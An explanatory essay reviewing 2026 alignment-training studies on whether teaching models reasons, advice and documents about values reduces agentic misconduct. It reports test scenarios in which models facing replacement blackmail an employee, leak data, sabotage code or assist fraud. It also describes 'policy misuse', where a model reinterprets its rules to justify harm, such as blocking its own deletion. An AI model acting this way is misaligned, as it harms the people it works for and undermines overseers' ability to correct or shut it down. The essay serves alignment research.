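Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on near-copies.

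A good score on the blackmail test is therefore weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of misconduct in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

The advice set differed from the tests more in form than in subject. Its makers began by telling Claude which failing worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for principles relevant to it. Even so, the lesson had to transfer fairly far, from advising a person about a dilemma to resisting temptation as an agent with access to email.

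Leaving out the final rewrite raised misconduct to 19%, hardly better than no training. This shows that the quality of the replies matters a great deal, but not which aspect of their quality matters. The replies from step 5 were already meant to follow the constitution and presumably gave reasons too, so the rewrite could have improved the reasons, the advice itself or both.

In these experiments, "reasoning" means the explanation Claude gives the user. Kutasov and colleagues switched off extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it replies, in all of these training sets. So they trained the model to explain good conduct to other people, and its own conduct improved. When the trained model faced the situation with Kyle, it wrote out five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and decided to accept the shutdown. Writing out the considerations may itself help a model act on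 them, as writing out intermediate steps helps with arithmetic.

### Telling a model what its values are

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution directly. They fine-tuned base models on artificial documents about it, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and then on a small set of ordinary conversations. To compare documents with dialogues, they turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the document's text, lightly reworded.

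Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and made up fewer details about it, regardless of the documents' style. On open-ended questions about values, the documents were only slightly better. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn facts mainly from documents, during pretraining, and learn from conversations how to use those facts. A model trained on the dialogues might also learn that the assistant tends to invent things when people ask about its values.

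It seems best, then, to teach the constitution's contents by simply telling the model, as Goldman thinks teachers may often do. But a model can know what values it is meant to have without acting on them. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that after early versions of the document training, Gemini 3 Flash could list the traits its developers wanted but did not reliably show them in conversation. The models in Anthropic's experiments did better on the blackmail test the more they remembered, but they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

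Kutasov and colleagues also wrote stories about AIs that behave admirably, with narration that explains the characters' decisions. In one experiment, training on a large set of documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories matter, and suspect that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

An earlier experiment, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), gives a reason for caution. It trained one copy of a model on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which an AI chooses the right action, with an explanation of why it avoided the wrong one, and another copy on scenarios in which the AI chooses wrongly. Both copies then trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. On most conversational tests, they behaved about equally well, and at least as well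 as a model that had seen neither set of scenarios. The three models did not differ significantly on tests where they acted as agents.

OpenAI suggests that training a model on text about good or bad AIs may help simply by making the subject more prominent. Kutasov and colleagues report no comparison with stories about badly behaved AIs, so this could also explain some of the gains they found. But OpenAI used a different kind of document and gave its models no safety training afterwards. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour.

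### The same examples with different reasons

Examples of good conduct usually fit more than one principle. A model that sees someone choose cream cheese over Brie could infer a preference for cheap food, American food or just cream cheese. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), the other Anthropic study, tested whether documents could determine which principle a model learns.

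In one experiment, two copies of a small Llama model were first trained on different documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a commitment to affordability, and the other explained the same preferences by a commitment to American values. Both copies were then fine-tuned identically on conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

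Since the examples were identical, the documents must have made the difference. The explanations and the examples worked together, though. Models trained on the documents without the cheese examples showed the values less strongly. Judd's lesson on refraction similarly combined a principle with practice.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports a further check by Li and colleagues, which found that documents had to present a behaviour as a consequence of a value. Merely mentioning the two together was not enough. This is probably the best evidence that models learn from the reasons themselves, and not just from extra text on the same subject. It does not show that models can tell good reasons from bad ones, since each copy adopted the explanation it was given.

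Li and colleagues then applied the method to misconduct. They wrote a model spec about self-preservation (a model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave, like Claude's constitution). It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents about this spec, then on short conversations that followed it. In the tests, a model acts as a company's email agent, encounters evidence that it may be replaced, and has a chance to do harm, for example by leaking data. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which the model did harm.

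| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 54 |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents about the spec, then conversations | 5 | 7 |

The comparison in the middle row follows the first stage of deliberative alignment. The documents helped even when the conversations after them contained no written-out reasoning, so a model can learn reasons in one kind of text and use them in another. With up to 80,000 conversations, though, training Qwen3-32B on written-out reasoning alone worked as well, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero, so the documents mostly reduced the number of examples needed. The short conversations were very different from the tests, but the spec dealt directly with the temptation the tests contain.

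The conduct also seems to last longer if a model trains on the documents first. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) gave two of Li and colleagues' models further training on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the model trained only on conversations had lost 88% of its improvement, while the model first trained on the documents had lost 39%. De la Fuente and Conmy ran each test only once.

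### Rules with and without explanations

Developers disagree about whether to give a model clear rules or to explain the values behind them. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the reasons for each, and a third divided them into many detailed subrules. The last two were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training text for all three.

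Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct. The clearest difference was in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its rules to justify a harmful action. In The Decoder's example, a model treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule is meant to prevent. The table gives the rate of policy misuse as a percentage.

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
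|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with explanations | 2 | 0 |

The longer specs contained the same amount of text, so the comparison between them is fair. A model that knows what a rule is for has less room to distort its meaning. But adding subrules also helped, so some of the benefit of explanations may come from saying more about each rule.

Policy misuse also points to a risk of training on reasoning in general, because a model that twists its rules does so through reasoning. Training on long mathematical traces similarly made models more likely to justify harmful replies.

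In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found much less benefit from explanations. They trained a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reason for the rules, and another said the model had to follow them because its constitution assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, a commitment to America. For instance, it explained the rule against harm by saying that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

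The models learned these reasons. When they were asked to explain their choices, one model's answers cited its constitution and another's cited benefits to America. But the models differed little on tests of misconduct and honesty, both before and after further training that rewarded them for breaking the rules.

The result is evidence against the idea that any explanation improves conduct. It is weaker evidence against the idea that good explanations do, because national advantage has little to do with why harming people is wrong and gives no guidance on what counts as harm. Similarly, a pupil who learns not to steal because it would embarrass the school has a reason that doesn't help much with unfamiliar cases. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so small differences between the models could be due to chance.

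### Reasons or better data?

Examples that give good reasons also tend to be longer, more careful and more varied than examples that don't. Any of these differences could explain Anthropic's gains.

Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut some of their training sets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples was not responsible, though the examples with more reasoning could still have been longer. The advice did not depend on a more capable teacher either, because Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote it and trained on it.

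Varied training data helps even without reasons. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added more varied system prompts and descriptions of unneeded tools to their reinforcement learning conversations, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Misconduct on the tests then fell faster. Variety may also have contributed to the effect of the advice, which covered many subjects and whose messages were revised to avoid repetition.

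Models also pick up patterns that no single example reveals. Google DeepMind trained Gemini on conversations in which asking for clarification was reasonable, and the model began to ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The effect of training data can also depend on which model wrote it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared training on harmless records of tool use that Gemini and Claude had written under identical instructions. Models leaked information in 4.6% of cases before training, 11.0% after training on Claude's records, and 15.5% after training on Gemini's.

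De la Fuente and Conmy tested the role of reasons more directly, with a much simpler behaviour. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then tested whether it would also box its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. After training on the solutions alone, the model boxed 10.3% of these answers. When each training solution began with the statement that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%.

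De la Fuente and Conmy also replaced that sentence with one that said only that the question came from a larger set of problems. The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, down to 21.5%, and they cannot explain why any of them worked. Without this comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the meaning of the added sentence. The sentence about boxing states a general rule without justifying it, so the experiment shows that stating a principle helps but doesn't test whether explaining one does.

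In a more realistic experiment, they trained another small Qwen model to give weight to animal suffering. One set of training replies explicitly gave animal welfare as the reason for its recommendations. Another set made the same practical recommendations for ordinary reasons. For example, a reply might recommend a humane mousetrap because it is easier to clean. The model trained on the animal welfare reasons showed more concern for animals on new questions. But the test scored how much concern the model expressed, and removing those reasons had also removed much of that concern from the training data.

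A similar comparison for misconduct would be more informative, because the test could score what the model does instead of what it says. A developer could rewrite each reply in Anthropic's advice set to the same length and standard, keeping the recommendation but giving only practical reasons. A second version could give poor moral reasons for the same recommendations. If misconduct stayed near 1% with both versions, the original reasons would not explain the low rate. None of these studies reports such a test. Leaving out the final rewrite does not replace it, because that rewrite could change everything about a reply at once.

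Google DeepMind's work supports the practical part of Anthropic's findings. Its researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on conversations made in a similar way, mostly advice on difficult problems. The model's behaviour improved on all four unfamiliar tests, including one in which it played a therapist to a client with delusions. Adding documents improved most results. The researchers judged critique and rewriting to be the most important stage, but they did not test each stage separately or compare replies with and without reasons.

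All these methods teach a model one set of values. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train a model to reason about whichever principles it is given. The model drafts a reply, criticises it using a constitution and writes a final version. Each training question comes with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool, so the model can't succeed by learning one set of rules, and people can give it new principles after training. This is closer to the skill Siegel wants students to have, except that someone else still chooses the principles.
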